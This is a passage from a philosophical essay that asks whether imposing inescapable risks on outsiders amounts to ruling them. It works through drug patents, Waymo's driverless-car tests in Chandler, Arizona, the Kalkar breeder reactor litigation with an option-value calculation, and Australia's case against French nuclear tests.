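The lack of exit matters here because it can extend one party's rule to people whom that party never addresses. But it can do so only by extending the reach of an existing order. The Indian firms are therefore a poor test of the exposure thesis, since they are already bound by a law. The patients are a better test. They cannot escape the higher price, and nobody can compensate a patient who has died for want of a drug. If the thesis is right, some patients are subjects of the foreign governments that insisted on the patents.

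### One lasting constraint on something vital

Marco Miglino (2021), in *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, asks how much coercion gives someone a claim to a vote. Those who understand subjection as coercion mostly agree that coercion matters when it interferes with a person's life plan, the long-term projects around which she organises her life, but they disagree about when it does so. Some count only the constant coercion that a state exercises over its long-term residents, while others think much less can be enough. Miglino proposes to measure the importance of the affected area of life, the number of rules, and how long they last. An area is important if people need autonomy there in order to have it elsewhere, as they do in choosing whom to associate with, or if people generally tie their dignity to it, as many do with food.

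Miglino imagines a tourist spending a few days in a country that punishes smoking with ten years in prison. The penalty is harsh, but she can smoke again when she gets home, so the law hardly affects her life plan. Traffic rules are numerous and apply for decades, but few people build their lives around how fast they may drive. A law that made all citizens wear a uniform every day would be a single rule, but it would deprive them for life of a way of expressing who they are. Miglino concludes that coercion seriously limits autonomy only if it is both important and long-lasting, and that it need not involve many rules. In his view, immigration laws meet both conditions, so everyone in the world should have a say in every country's immigration policy. He includes people who have no wish to move, arguing that an ascetic who desires nothing is still not free in a prison cell.

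If Miglino is right, a person can have a claim to a vote without living under a whole body of law, which removes one obstacle for the exposure thesis. If a single rule about clothing can matter enough to support such a claim, a single lifelong threat to someone's survival surely can as well. But his criteria measure how much coercion matters and do not make anything else coercive. He counts a missing option as a violation of autonomy only if another agent has directly and intentionally taken it away. A man can complain of such a violation if somebody has decided that he may not have an Aston Martin, but not if he is too poor to buy one or the company has withdrawn the model.

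Under this requirement, the people coerced by the Indian patents are not the people with the most at stake. A firm that copies a protected drug faces a court order, but few people's life plans depend on selling one product among many. A patient's life may depend on the drug, but nobody has forbidden her to take it. She faces a higher price, which puts her in much the same position as the man who cannot afford the car.

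The separation is not entirely clean. If the patient orders a cheap copy from abroad, customs officers may seize it, and then the law does keep the drug from her. Police would likewise stop a poor man who drove an Aston Martin out of the showroom without paying. Most prices depend on property rights that somebody is ready to enforce, so a critic could say that Miglino finds no coercion in poverty only because the poor man in his example never tries to take the car. That criticism has some force against drawing a sharp line in trade, but none in the case of the poisoned lake, where the villagers fall ill and no guard or judge confronts them whatever they try to do. Trade therefore supports the exposure thesis less than it first seemed to, because when trade rules look most like rule over the patient, someone is enforcing them.

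The patient may still have a claim to be heard. In *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights* (2024), Carol Gould observes that states, corporations and bodies such as the WTO make decisions that affect the basic life chances of people outside them. She thinks outsiders should have "democratic input" into a decision if it could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. Decision-makers would have to hear from these people rather than imagine what they want. Sometimes this would require full rights of participation, and sometimes only a chance to influence the deliberations. Kim Angell goes further and would give people a say in proportion to how much a decision affects their ability to revise and pursue a life plan, whether or not it coerces them. Miglino objects that the electorate would then change too often for democracy to work well. That objection counts against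 distributing votes in this way, but it doesn't bear on whether the patient has a ruler. Gould and Angell both use versions of the all-affected principle, so neither has to show that anyone rules the patient.

A defender of the exposure thesis could reply that the poisoned lake is a poor example because the polluters, like the careless smoker on the ship, have no control over the people they endanger. If the polluters had a sluice that let them raise or lower the amount of poison at will, and the villagers knew about it, their position would be closer to that of the man in the powder room. But he had barricaded himself in with a lit match, while they may only want to get rid of their waste. It is hard to say whether leverage that nobody has tried to use is already a settled power to fix the terms on which the villagers live, or becomes one only when the polluters start using it to get something.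 World trade cannot help us decide, because a trade rule always requires somebody to do something.

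## Driverless cars in Chandler, Arizona: imposing a risk as a claim to authority

A company that tests driverless cars on public streets decides what dangers residents meet outside their front doors, even though it gives them no instructions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began testing self-driving minivans in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2016. Cuthbertson reported in *People are slashing tyres and throwing rocks at self-driving cars in Arizona* (2018) that police in one of those suburbs, Chandler, recorded 21 incidents in two years in which residents attacked or threatened the vans or their test drivers. A man came out of a park and slashed the tyre of a van stopped at a junction. Others threw rocks, and one man aimed a gun at a van as it passed his driveway.

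Police also warned Erik O'Polka, who had reportedly tried several times to run the vans off the road with his Jeep. He and his wife Elizabeth said they turned against Waymo after one of its vans nearly hit their ten-year-old son, who was playing in a cul-de-sac. According to Quartz's *I don't want to be their real-world mistake*, which draws on *New York Times* interviews, Elizabeth complained that nobody had asked whether the family wanted to be part of a "beta test", a trial of an unfinished product on the public.

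Ryan Randazzo, who covered the attacks for the *Arizona Republic*, said in the KGOU interview *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019) that mistakes by the vans set off almost none of them. Some people worried about jobs or the vans' cameras, and some simply disliked having the technology near their homes. Some also mentioned a pedestrian whom one of Uber's test cars had killed in neighbouring Tempe in March 2018. The attacks are therefore poor evidence of what residents in general objected to, but the O'Polkas' complaint is clear enough to examine.

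Waymo's vans had not injured the O'Polkas or their son. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a "pure risk". In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use the case to ask what is wrong with imposing a pure risk on someone, and compare four earlier answers.

### Control, expectations and lost options

Aaron James imagines a friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun doesn't fire, and you never find out. James thinks you still have a complaint, because people have a basic interest in avoiding certain dangers, especially when they have no control over their exposure. One way to respect that interest is to give them some control. For example, Waymo could have published its routes and hours so that parents knew when to keep their children off the street. Maheshwari and Nyholm object that James explains why it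 matters that you lack control, but not why it matters that somebody else has that control.

Rahul Kumar discusses a drunk driver who speeds past a pedestrian without hitting her. He says that the driver has taken her life in his hands, which sounds like a description of power. But he explains the wrong by saying that she was entitled to expect drivers to keep the danger within acceptable limits, and this one did not. On that view, the O'Polkas' complaint depends on how safely the vans drove. If they were as safe as ordinary cars, the family would have little to object to, even though nobody had asked them.

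John Oberdiek and Maria Paola Ferretti both appeal to the options people lose. Oberdiek adopts Joseph Raz's view that an autonomous person needs enough worthwhile options, and he compares imposing a risk to laying traps in someone's path. She may never step on one, but she has fewer safe ways to go. In a note to *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), he adds that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who spends her working life in the city, so not every risk reduces autonomy.

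In a review of the article on the legal website Jotwell, Anthony Sebok asks what happens once the danger has passed. Suppose someone points a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at you while you eat dinner, pulls the trigger, and nothing happens. If you never noticed, you seem to have the same options afterwards as before. Another commentator on the site doubts that the seriousness of a risk can be measured by the options it removes. A gun that will kill you only if you stay in your chair removes one option, while a device that will kill you if you move removes all the others, but the gun is the greater threat if you were planning to stay.

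Sebok's objection is weaker in Chandler, because the vans kept coming back. Parents who knew this had to choose every afternoon between keeping a child indoors and accepting the danger. Ferretti would say that they had lost part of their freedom, which she understands as the range of options open to a person without external impediments. Maheshwari and Nyholm think this leaves out the power of whoever removed the options. A burst water main could make the cul-de-sac just as unsafe for a week without anyone exercising power over the people who live there. If Waymo had built the neighbourhood a fenced playground, the boy would have had somewhere safe to play, but his mother could still have objected that nobody had consulted her about the risk.

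### Whether endangering someone claims a right over her

Oberdiek's further claim comes closer to treating risk as a form of rule. He says that people who impose risks on others make "claims of authority" over their lives, and in particular over the options that make up their autonomy. In his view, they act on the mistaken presumption that they may exercise an authority that belongs to someone else. If this is true of everyone who endangers another person, the exposure thesis looks much stronger, since rulers typically claim a right to direct the people they rule.

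But a drunk driver need not claim anything. If a police officer stopped him, he might admit at once that he had no right to be on the road. He seems much more like a bicycle thief than like someone who claims authority. The thief usually knows that the bicycle belongs to someone else, and disregards the owner's right without claiming to be the owner. A neighbour would claim authority over the bicycle if he took it, insisted that it was his and expected the owner to ask before riding it.

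Oberdiek might answer that the presumption lies in what the driver does, whatever he believes or would admit. The pedestrian had the right to decide how much danger she should face, at least beyond the ordinary dangers of traffic, and the driver decided it for her. This explains why she can complain even if he never saw her. But by the same reasoning, the thief would be claiming a right to the bicycle, and anyone who broke a promise would be claiming a right to release himself from it. Almost every wrong would become a claim of authority, and such claims could no longer help us distinguish rulers from other people who treat us badly.

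The driver also makes no demand on the pedestrian. Valentini's schoolteacher would treat a refusal to sit the exam as disobedience, but the driver has no wishes about where the pedestrian goes. Whether she jumps onto the pavement or stays where she is, she is neither obeying nor defying him.

The "beta test" fits Oberdiek's account better. People normally decide for themselves whether to take part in an experiment. Waymo wanted to test its vans on real streets with other people on them, so the residents were useful to it in a way that pedestrians are not useful to a drunk driver. Elizabeth O'Polka could fairly say that the company had enrolled her family in an experiment without asking.

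Even so, enrolling people is different from claiming a right to make their decisions. Waymo would presumably have said that nobody needs permission from the residents of a street to drive along it. Waymo would then be denying that the decision belonged to the O'Polkas, not claiming to have taken over their right to decide. Someone who practises the piano at noon likewise denies that the neighbours have a veto, but doesn't claim to govern them.

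Maheshwari and Nyholm have a different doubt about Oberdiek. He describes people who only presume that they have authority, whereas the risk-imposers in their examples actually have power. In one example, employers early in the coronavirus pandemic sent janitors to clean offices without telling them that infected people had been there. Ms Carrion, a janitor in a similar position at Citigroup, said she would not have gone to work if she had known. Her employers had authority over her, because they could tell her where to go and dismiss her if she refused. Waymo had Arizona's permission to use the roads, but this did not oblige the O'Polkas to do anything the company said. They had to obey the traffic laws around its vans, as around any other car, but those laws came from the state.

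### Power without checks

Maheshwari and Nyholm propose that the wrong in such cases is domination. On their account, a risk is dominating when the person who imposes it has unchecked power over what others can safely do, and they cannot avoid, resist or contest it. Drawing on Philip Pettit, they call power unchecked if its holder can use it at will and with impunity. They also require that the people at risk depend on the holder because they cannot easily get away, as in Lovett's account of exit costs. These conditions come in degrees. A swimming coach exposes learners to some danger but hardly dominates one who can find another coach.

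In their account of the Chandler case, companies moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules. Arizona did not require certain special safety licences, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. State officials and the companies made the decisions, and the technical and legal detail made it hard for anyone else to challenge them.

It is easy to accept that the residents had no say, but less clear that the companies could act with impunity. After the death in Tempe, Arizona's governor banned Uber from testing, and Waymo had to consider that he might ban it too. An injured resident could also have sued. But these checks mainly apply after harm has happened. A family whose son had only a near miss could have complained to the company, called the police or campaigned for a new law, and none of these would necessarily have kept the vans off their street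 the next day.

One objection to the account is that domination may come before the risk. Ms Carrion's employers already had power over her, so perhaps the dangerous shift was only one way of using it. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that imposing a risk can deepen an existing domination or extend it to a new part of someone's life. An employer who used to control only a worker's hours may come to control her health as well. That seems right, but in such cases the risk adds to a power the employer already had. Chandler is the more useful case because Waymo had no earlier power over the O'Polkas.

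Another objection is that the account covers too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park slightly endangers strangers, at her own discretion and without their consent, and every driver does the same to other drivers. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that such acts may involve a little domination, which counts against them, but the benefits often outweigh it. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) examines a similar difficulty, that a right not to have risks imposed on us could forbid all ordinary activities. He considers replies that count only risks above some threshold as violations, or that allow people to impose risks if they pay compensation, and finds serious practical problems with both.

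Even if the appeal to benefits helps to show whether imposing a risk is wrong, it cannot help to show who rules whom. A ruler who does his subjects a great deal of good is still their ruler. If the frisbee player ruled the people on the next blanket even slightly, the pleasure of the game would not change that. Maheshwari and Nyholm also hold that two drunk drivers who endanger each other dominate each other, but it would be very strange to call each the other's subject. Domination in their sense therefore covers more than rule does.

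Maheshwari and Nyholm also consider the objection that their account covers too little. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, exposing them to a risk of harmful mutations. The wrong he did them does not seem to be a loss of independence, and Pettit intends his account of freedom for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that imposing a risk can be wrong for different reasons in different cases, and that one such reason is a failure of care. Their reply also matters in Chandler, where the van nearly hit a child. Endangering the boy may have been wrong simply because it was careless, while his parents could complain that others had the power to endanger him.

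### Pettit's definition and the part played by probability

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a New York University colloquium, Pettit restates his view that an agent dominates a person in a choice if the agent can interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. He counts it as interference to remove one of her options, replace it with another, mislead her about it or credibly threaten to do any of these things. Someone can replace an option by making it more likely that she will lose something by choosing it. An employer who could dismiss a worker for criticising the government dominates her even if he lets her say what she likes, because she speaks only with his permission.

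This definition suits the exposure thesis better than Oberdiek's claim does. It does not require those who create a risk to claim authority, and raising the chance of an injury can count as interference. For example, letting a child play outside becomes a different option once a van that may fail to stop for him is driving around the neighbourhood.

Pettit adds two restrictions. First, the person who dominates must know that he has the power, although the person he dominates need not. The careless smoker on the ship would not meet this condition if he did not know there was gunpowder beside him. Waymo would meet it, since it put human drivers in its vans to take over when something went wrong. Second, domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects a person's basic liberties, which are the choices that people in her society need to flourish. She should be secure enough in these to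 look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

Basic liberties must also be liberties that everybody can enjoy at the same time. The O'Polkas could not have a basic liberty to a street without traffic if other people had a liberty to drive. Someone has to decide which vehicles may use the road and how safe they must be, and in Chandler that was mainly the state of Arizona. If any party had settled power over the terms on which the family lived with the vans, it was the state, which already ruled them.

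A critic might say that power doesn't matter here if accidents are very unlikely. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, considers the general objection that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible. She answers that probability matters only in some cases. A slave is unfree however unlikely his master is to interfere, because the law and other slave owners will support the master if he changes his mind. An opportunistic mugger does not dominate the people he might rob, as long as the police and the public would normally oppose him. Between these cases is what she calls "contingent domination". A police officer who wants to mistreat a black man may or may not find colleagues who will cover for him, and the man is unfree in proportion to the chance that they will. Laborde would measure that chance by what people in the man's position have good reason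 to believe, provided their evidence is not false.

Laborde's example of the mugger makes it hard to accept Maheshwari and Nyholm's view that a drunk driver dominates the people he endangers. Like the mugger, the driver acts without other people's help and against the law. Ruling someone requires settled power, so Laborde's account is the better guide to rule here, even if the driver wrongs everyone he passes.

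Laborde's distinction also helps to separate the chance that a van would hit someone in Chandler from the chance that Waymo could go on testing as it liked. A good safety record lowers only the first. Such a record would not have answered Elizabeth O'Polka's complaint that nobody had asked her, but it would have made it harder to say that the tests decided her family's basic life prospects. On the second, Waymo had the state's open permission, which makes it look more like the master than the mugger. But Laborde holds that power does not dominate anyone if suitable rules control how its holder may use it, and traffic law, lawsuits and the governor all limited Waymo to some extent. She also sets companies and other collective bodies aside, so her account does not settle the case.

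### What the residents and the state could still change

The O'Polkas could not easily avoid the vans while they lived in Chandler. They could keep their son indoors, which meant giving up the option they wanted to protect, or they could move. Moving would have been expensive and disruptive, but people do it because of poor schools or long commutes, and for most families it would not have been the unbearable hardship that the exposure thesis requires. The vans also added only a little to the danger that ordinary traffic already posed. The family therefore does not meet the conditions of the thesis, so the fact that Waymo did not rule them cannot refute it.

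Waymo could have avoided exposing residents to the risk at all. Erik O'Polka pointed out that the company could test elsewhere. His street would have lost no immediate benefit if it had, although Waymo hoped that its technology would eventually make roads safer for everyone.

The state could also have ended the exposure at any time, as it did with Uber's cars. Maheshwari and Nyholm write that the experiment in Chandler eventually came to a halt, but Waymo's programme continued. Stern's *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops* describes a crash that one of Waymo's driverless vehicles caused in October 2020 by stopping unexpectedly in the middle of the road. According to The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021), some people in Phoenix had been asking the company since 2018 to be more open and to explain its crashes better. If they had persuaded the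 state to withdraw its permission, the danger from the vans would have ended once they left the road. Withdrawing permission could not have undone a fatal crash, though, and the governor banned Uber's tests only after one had happened.

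## The Kalkar reactor: inescapable risk and decisions that cannot be undone

A state can order a test van off the road within a day, but the plutonium a reactor makes stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. In December 1972, two ministers of North Rhine-Westphalia, a West German state, issued the first permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was to be a "fast breeder", a reactor that makes new fuel while it runs. Its core would burn a mixture of uranium and plutonium, and neutrons from the core would turn a surrounding layer of uranium into more plutonium. Supporters hoped that breeders would supply almost unlimited energy despite the scarcity of natural uranium.

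A farmer who lived about a kilometre from the site sued in February 1973 to have the permit annulled. He lost that October and appealed. In August 1977 the appeal court in Münster suspended his case because it believed that the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 violated the constitution by letting officials license breeder reactors. Only the German Federal Constitutional Court could settle that question, and it unanimously upheld the Act on 8 August 1978 in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

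The Münster judges worried more about what the reactor would lead to than about the reactor itself. Breeders need plutonium from the spent fuel of ordinary reactors, so the country would have to store, transport and reprocess large amounts of it. If reprocessing stopped, people would have to bury plutonium with a half-life of 24,390 years and pass on their knowledge of the burial site to every later generation. The judges called these constraints "irreversible" and thought that only parliament could take responsibility for them. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's account of his case, the farmer argued that an accident at Kalkar could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer, and that a major accident at a reprocessing plant would be a lasting disaster for all of Central Europe.

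The federal government answered that the danger was not new. The ordinary reactors that Germany already had or was building could produce about 3,600 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly as much as the entire Kalkar fuel cycle would contain. But if the farmer was right about the scale of a possible accident, millions of people could have escaped it only by leaving their part of the continent, and nobody could have undone it.

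### Parliament's decision and the citizens' burden

In the constitutional court's view, only the legislature could decide whether to permit nuclear power, because permitting it would so deeply affect citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions. The court did not think that parliament had to settle every important political question, and the German constitution leaves some of them to the chancellor, for example. The judges were applying a doctrine that the Bundestag's research service describes as a sliding scale. The more essential a matter is, the more of it parliament must regulate itself rather than leave to officials.

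The court found that parliament had met this requirement. The Act covered plutonium, and the official explanation of the bill had mentioned reactors that produce it. Parliament did not have to state in the Act that it accepted every possible consequence, just as it did not have to state in the road traffic laws that it accepted accidents. But it would have to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments undermined the reasons for it.

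The second holding was that officials could issue a licence only if, according to the latest science and technology, serious damage was practically out of the question. The worse the possible damage, the less likely it had to be. The farmer could not demand more than this. The judges thought that anyone who insisted on absolute safety misunderstood the limits of human knowledge and would have to ban almost every technology. Some uncertainty always remains beyond the point where "practical reason" can judge a danger, and the court held that this uncertainty is inescapable and that all citizens must bear it as a socially acceptable burden. *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a pamphlet by the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, gives the German wording as "von allen Bürgern zu tragen" ("to be borne by all citizens").

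The judges used "inescapable" in a different sense from the exposure thesis. They meant that no society can use technology without accepting some uncertainty, which doesn't mean that a society needs a particular reactor. The farmer had argued that demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had assumed, and that parliament had to choose the safer of two ways of meeting it. The court left that choice to parliament, so Germans had to live with the remaining risk from Kalkar only as long as their representatives wanted breeder reactors.

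This makes the burden easier to justify, because the people who bear it also elect the parliament that can remove it. The judges relied instead on the limits of human knowledge, which are the same in a dictatorship. But few people would accept those limits as a sufficient justification if a dictator made all his subjects bear the uncertainties of his reactor.

The farmer's case does not support the exposure thesis, because West Germany already ruled him through its laws. His Dutch neighbours are more relevant, because fallout from Kalkar could have reached them even though they were not German citizens and could not vote for the Bundestag, the German parliament. Near the end of the judgment, the judges acknowledged that reactors could endanger people abroad. They gave this as one reason for letting officials refuse a licence even to an applicant who met all the conditions, since that discretion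 would make international cooperation easier. They did not say whether foreigners had to bear the remaining risk, or why they should.

The Dutch did have a part in Kalkar, though. It was a joint project with the Netherlands and Belgium, and Dutch households helped pay for it through a levy on their electricity bills. Dutch citizens could vote against the parties that had imposed the levy, and perhaps end their country's part in the project. But German authorities issued the permits, and the Dutch could not vote in elections to the Bundestag.

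In 1977 a contributor to *Wehrt euch, leistet Widerstand* ("Defend yourselves, resist"), published by the German civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, argued that parliament had no right to take such a risk even for Germans. The writer thought people may decide to end their own lives, so nobody could object to reactors that endangered only those who applied for the licences or granted them. But a state acts on behalf of others, and the writer considered suicide by the hand of others to be murder. Taken literally, this argument would also stop a state from licensing cars or chemical plants, since these kill people who never asked for them. The argument is stronger for the Dutch, because the Bundestag could not even claim to be acting on their behalf.

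### A Dutch neighbour in a German court

In 1986 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, let a neighbour in the Netherlands challenge the licence for a German reactor at Lingen, in the Emsland region on the Dutch border. WISE's *Dutch group fights FRG reactor court* (1992), a report by an anti-nuclear news service, credits the victory to a group called Burgerinspraak over de Grens, or Civil Participation across Borders. The German government had refused to give foreign objectors any legal status. In 1992 Coen Hamers, a member of the group, was still the only individual using the decision to fight a German reactor.

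He had little success. In March 1992 a court in Lüneburg agreed with a lower court that the licence could stand. It allowed no further appeal, but the group appealed anyway. The reactor kept producing electricity until April 2023, when Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations.

The right to sue also let a neighbour raise fewer kinds of objection than a vote would. The EUFJE, a forum of European judges who specialise in environmental law, explains that in Germany a neighbour can challenge a permit only over an infringement of her own rights, and cannot sue on behalf of the public or the environment. A Dutch claimant could argue that the Emsland reactor endangered him, but not that Germany would be better off with wind turbines. He also could not expect the judges to assess the danger afresh, because the Federal Administrative Court had ruled in 1985, in a case about a planned reactor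 at Wyhl, that courts should not replace the licensing authority's scientific assessment with their own. Opponents of another reactor report in their statement of claim, IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegründung*, that a court later reminded them of this ruling.

A voter needs no such argument and can vote against a party because she dislikes reactors, even if every licence is lawful. But hers is one vote among tens of millions, whereas a single claimant who wins in court can stop a reactor. If a Dutch family living near Lingen had been made to choose between a vote in German elections and the right to sue, it might sensibly have chosen the right to sue.

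The case also shows how a state can recognise that it endangers someone without treating her as one of its subjects. The German court accepted that a German licence might violate the rights of a person living abroad. It did not have to find that Germany governed her, just as a theft victim does not have to show that the thief governs him. Dutch public bodies had used a similar remedy against France. According to *Klagebefugnis von Ausländern gegen grenzüberschreitende Umweltbelastungen* (1984), the province of North Holland and the city of Amsterdam were among those who challenged permits for Alsatian potash mines to discharge waste towards the Rhine, in a case that a Strasbourg court decided in 1983.

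The right to sue reduces Germany's power to do as it likes to its neighbours. On Pettit's account of domination, that is a gain in freedom even for people who never go to court. The size of the gain depends on whether anyone can win such a case, and Hamers's experience suggests that winning is difficult.

### Losing a vote for good

People who lose a vote usually obey the result, partly because they may win the next one. If 51 members of a parliament raise a tax against the wishes of 49, the 49 can repeal it if their side wins the next election. In *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"), a collection from 1984, the German political scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe drew attention to how much majority rule depends on this possibility. If the 51 approve a reactor instead, the other side can close it after the next election, but the plutonium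 will still be there, no matter how many later elections they win. If losers accept majority rule partly because they may later reverse its results, they have less reason to accept a decision that nobody can reverse.

A natural reply is that nearly every decision has some irreversible effect. Pupils who spend six years on a bad syllabus do not get those years back when a new government scraps it. A parliament that ends a war cannot revive the soldiers who died in it. If irreversible effects made majority decisions illegitimate, majorities could legitimately decide almost nothing.

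This reply shows that the argument has to be about degrees. A wasted school year and 24,390 years of radioactivity are both irreversible, but it would be odd to treat them alike. Opponents may reasonably demand more of the majority when a decision's effects will last much longer, harm many more people or be harder to compensate for. We cannot work out from Guggenberger and Offe's argument alone how much more opponents may demand, or at what point 51 per cent is no longer enough.

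Refusing to build can also be irreversible. The company behind Kalkar told the court that abandoning the reactor would deprive Germany of its chance to become independent of imported energy, end more than ten years of cooperation with the Dutch and Belgians, and leave the country far behind its competitors. It also claimed that stopping would cost Germany up to 2 billion marks, compared with about 1.1 billion to finish it. If a minority could veto every irreversible decision, it could also impose irreversible losses. Requiring a two-thirds majority would not solve this, because it would only make it easier to do nothing than to act.

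The company's losses differed in kind from the farmer's, however. Germany could have bought breeder technology from France later, but no amount of money would have removed plutonium from the soil of Central Europe. The reply is more convincing where the alternative to a reactor is a coal-fired power station, because its smoke also kills people. Both options then risk deaths, so irreversibility is no longer a reason to prefer one over the other.

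German nuclear policy turned out to be more reversible than opponents of nuclear power had feared. A left-wing majority passed a law in 2002 to phase nuclear power out, a conservative one extended the lives of the reactors in 2010, and in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the same conservative government decided to close them sooner after all. Energy companies sued, and in the *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016), the Bundesverfassungsgericht, the constitutional court that had decided the Kalkar case, largely upheld the faster phase-out but found that it unreasonably burdened the property of two of the companies. Germany eventually agreed to pay four companies about 2.4 billion euros, which it could afford. But later majorities could not undo the waste the reactors had already produced, and the social scientist Heiner Adamski pointed out after the judgment that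 Germany still had to develop a safe way of storing it permanently.

None of this makes the losing minority more subject to the state. The 49 must obey the tax law just as they must obey the Atomic Energy Act. They have a stronger complaint about the second because they can never fully reverse it, but the complaint is about how the state treats people it already rules. The argument is even less help to someone living in the Netherlands, who has not lost a German election and has no prospect of winning the next one. Guggenberger and Offe asked why losers should accept a decision made by a body to which they belong, and answering that question does not settle who should belong.

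### Building now or waiting

Another reason to treat irreversible decisions differently applies even when everyone agrees. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a society could either preserve or develop. Development would be permanent, but a society that preserved the area could still develop it later, when it might know more about the area's value. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives even someone who is indifferent to risk itself a reason to hold back. Economists call the advantage of keeping the choice open "option value".

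Suppose a country can build a reactor now or wait one period. The reactor has a 0.9 probability of being safe and bringing a gain of 100, and a 0.1 probability of causing a disaster and a loss of 500. The expected value of building now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Never building has a value of 0, so a government that compared only these two options would build now.

If the government waits, it will learn whether the reactor is safe, but the delay will reduce the gain by a tenth, to 90. It will then build only if the reactor is safe, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 90, or 81. Waiting reduces the expected gain by 9 but avoids an expected loss of 50, so it is better than building now by 41.

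This result depends on three assumptions:

- Waiting has to teach the government something. If it knew no more in the second period than in the first and built anyway, the expected value would be 81 − 50, or 31, which is less than the 40 from building at once.
- Delay must not be too expensive. If it cost more than five ninths of the gain, building now would be better even though waiting would reveal the truth. This is the strongest version of the company's point that stopping can also destroy options.
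- The disaster has to be hard to reverse. If the government could build now, discover the danger in time and remove it at a cost of D, building now would be worth 90 − 0.1 × D. That beats waiting whenever D is less than 90.

The first assumption was the difficult one at Kalkar, because nobody could learn much about running a large breeder without building one. The constitutional court treated the reactor as a prototype that would help parliament decide, in the 1990s at the earliest, whether to use breeders on an industrial scale. On this view, building Kalkar kept the larger choice open. The farmer replied that the prototype would automatically lead to more breeders, and cited figures for a system of 120 breeders in 2025.

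The farmer's fear did not come true. Four months after the judgment, members of parliament debated motions about the Kalkar reactor and a commission of inquiry (Deutscher Bundestag, *125. Sitzung*, 1978). After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, North Rhine-Westphalia and the federal government were in dispute over the reactor (Quimbee, *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*). The state lost in the constitutional court in 1990, but the reactor never opened. According to Marth's history of the project, *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs* (1994), the station was completed but not put into operation, and the project ended in 1991. The site is now an amusement park. The country therefore kept its option not to use breeders, although the farmer's fear was reasonable in 1978, when the money already spent was an argument for spending more.

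Option value explains why a careful government might wait, but the same reasoning applies to a hermit who rules nobody. If he drills beneath his only well, he may permanently poison the water and die, so he has good reason to wait until he knows more about the rock.

The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. Suppose all the gains from the reactor go to Germans and all the losses from a disaster fall on the Dutch. For the Germans, building now is worth 90 and waiting is worth 81, so they should build at once. For the Dutch, building now is worth −50 and waiting is worth 0, so they should want Germany to wait. A German government that considered only its own voters would ignore the Dutch losses, which are what make waiting better for everyone taken together. This is a good argument for giving the Dutch a hearing, a right to compensation or perhaps even a vote. But it rests on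 how the decision affects them, and it would be just as strong if Germany had no power over them apart from the reactor.

### Power before and after the decision

Whether irreversibility helps turn exposure into rule may depend on what cannot be undone. One possibility is the harm. People will give up a great deal to prevent a reactor accident that would kill them, and this can make whoever controls the reactor very powerful. The passenger who barricaded himself in the powder room could command the ship partly because an explosion would be irreversible. The crew might have refused to obey him if he had threatened only to soak their clothes.

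The irreversible decision may instead be the act that creates the danger. In that case, irreversibility tends to reduce the power of the person who acted. Once the passenger has dropped the match, he cannot get anything by threatening to drop it. Similarly, a government that could reopen a dangerous reactor whenever it liked might press its neighbours for concessions, but once the reactor had contaminated their soil, the government could offer them only compensation and an apology.

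Nuclear waste, the longest-lived danger, raises the same problem across time. Suppose that waste from the twentieth century leaks into a whole region's groundwater ten thousand years from now. The people there cannot leave or clean the water, and they fall seriously ill. They meet the conditions of the exposure thesis, yet it would be very strange to say that a parliament that vanished thousands of years earlier rules them. A defender of the thesis might point out that the dead often control the living, for instance through wills. But a will binds the heirs only because living judges enforce it, whereas the leak harms people without anyone enforcing the parliament's decision.

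The defender could restrict the thesis to dangers whose creators are still alive. That would deal with this case, but survival alone doesn't seem to be what matters. If the engineers who buried the waste were still alive but as helpless as everyone else to stop the leak, the people drinking the water could blame the engineers, but it is hard to see why they would be subject to them.

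## Nuclear fallout and greenhouse gases in court: does exposure from abroad count as control?

A government that is still testing bombs can stop whenever it likes, unlike engineers who cannot stop a leak and so have no power left over the people who drink the water. Between 1966 and 1974, France exploded nuclear weapons in the air above French Polynesia, mostly at Mururoa atoll, and winds carried radioactive particles over Australia and New Zealand. People there could hardly avoid the fallout without leaving the southern hemisphere, and nobody could remove the particles once they had spread. In May 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states.

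### Australia's right to decide

Four of the judges summarised Australia's case the following year (Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues (1974), in *Joint Dissenting Opinion*). Australia argued that international law now prohibited all nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and that France was interfering with the freedom of the high seas by polluting them and closing parts of them to ships. It also argued that the fallout violated its sovereignty over its territory. It said that harmful matter had entered without permission, and that it had been denied its independent right to determine what happened on its territory, in particular whether anyone could expose its people to artificial radiation. It called this right its "decisional sovereignty".

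Australia appointed its chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, as an additional judge on the case. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Garfield Barwick*, he understood the argument to be that every modern state has to consider whether to let in radioactive material, which has some beneficial uses. Australia therefore had a rule to accept it only if the benefit made up for any harm, given the radiation already there. The French tests added radiation without giving Australia a chance to apply this rule.

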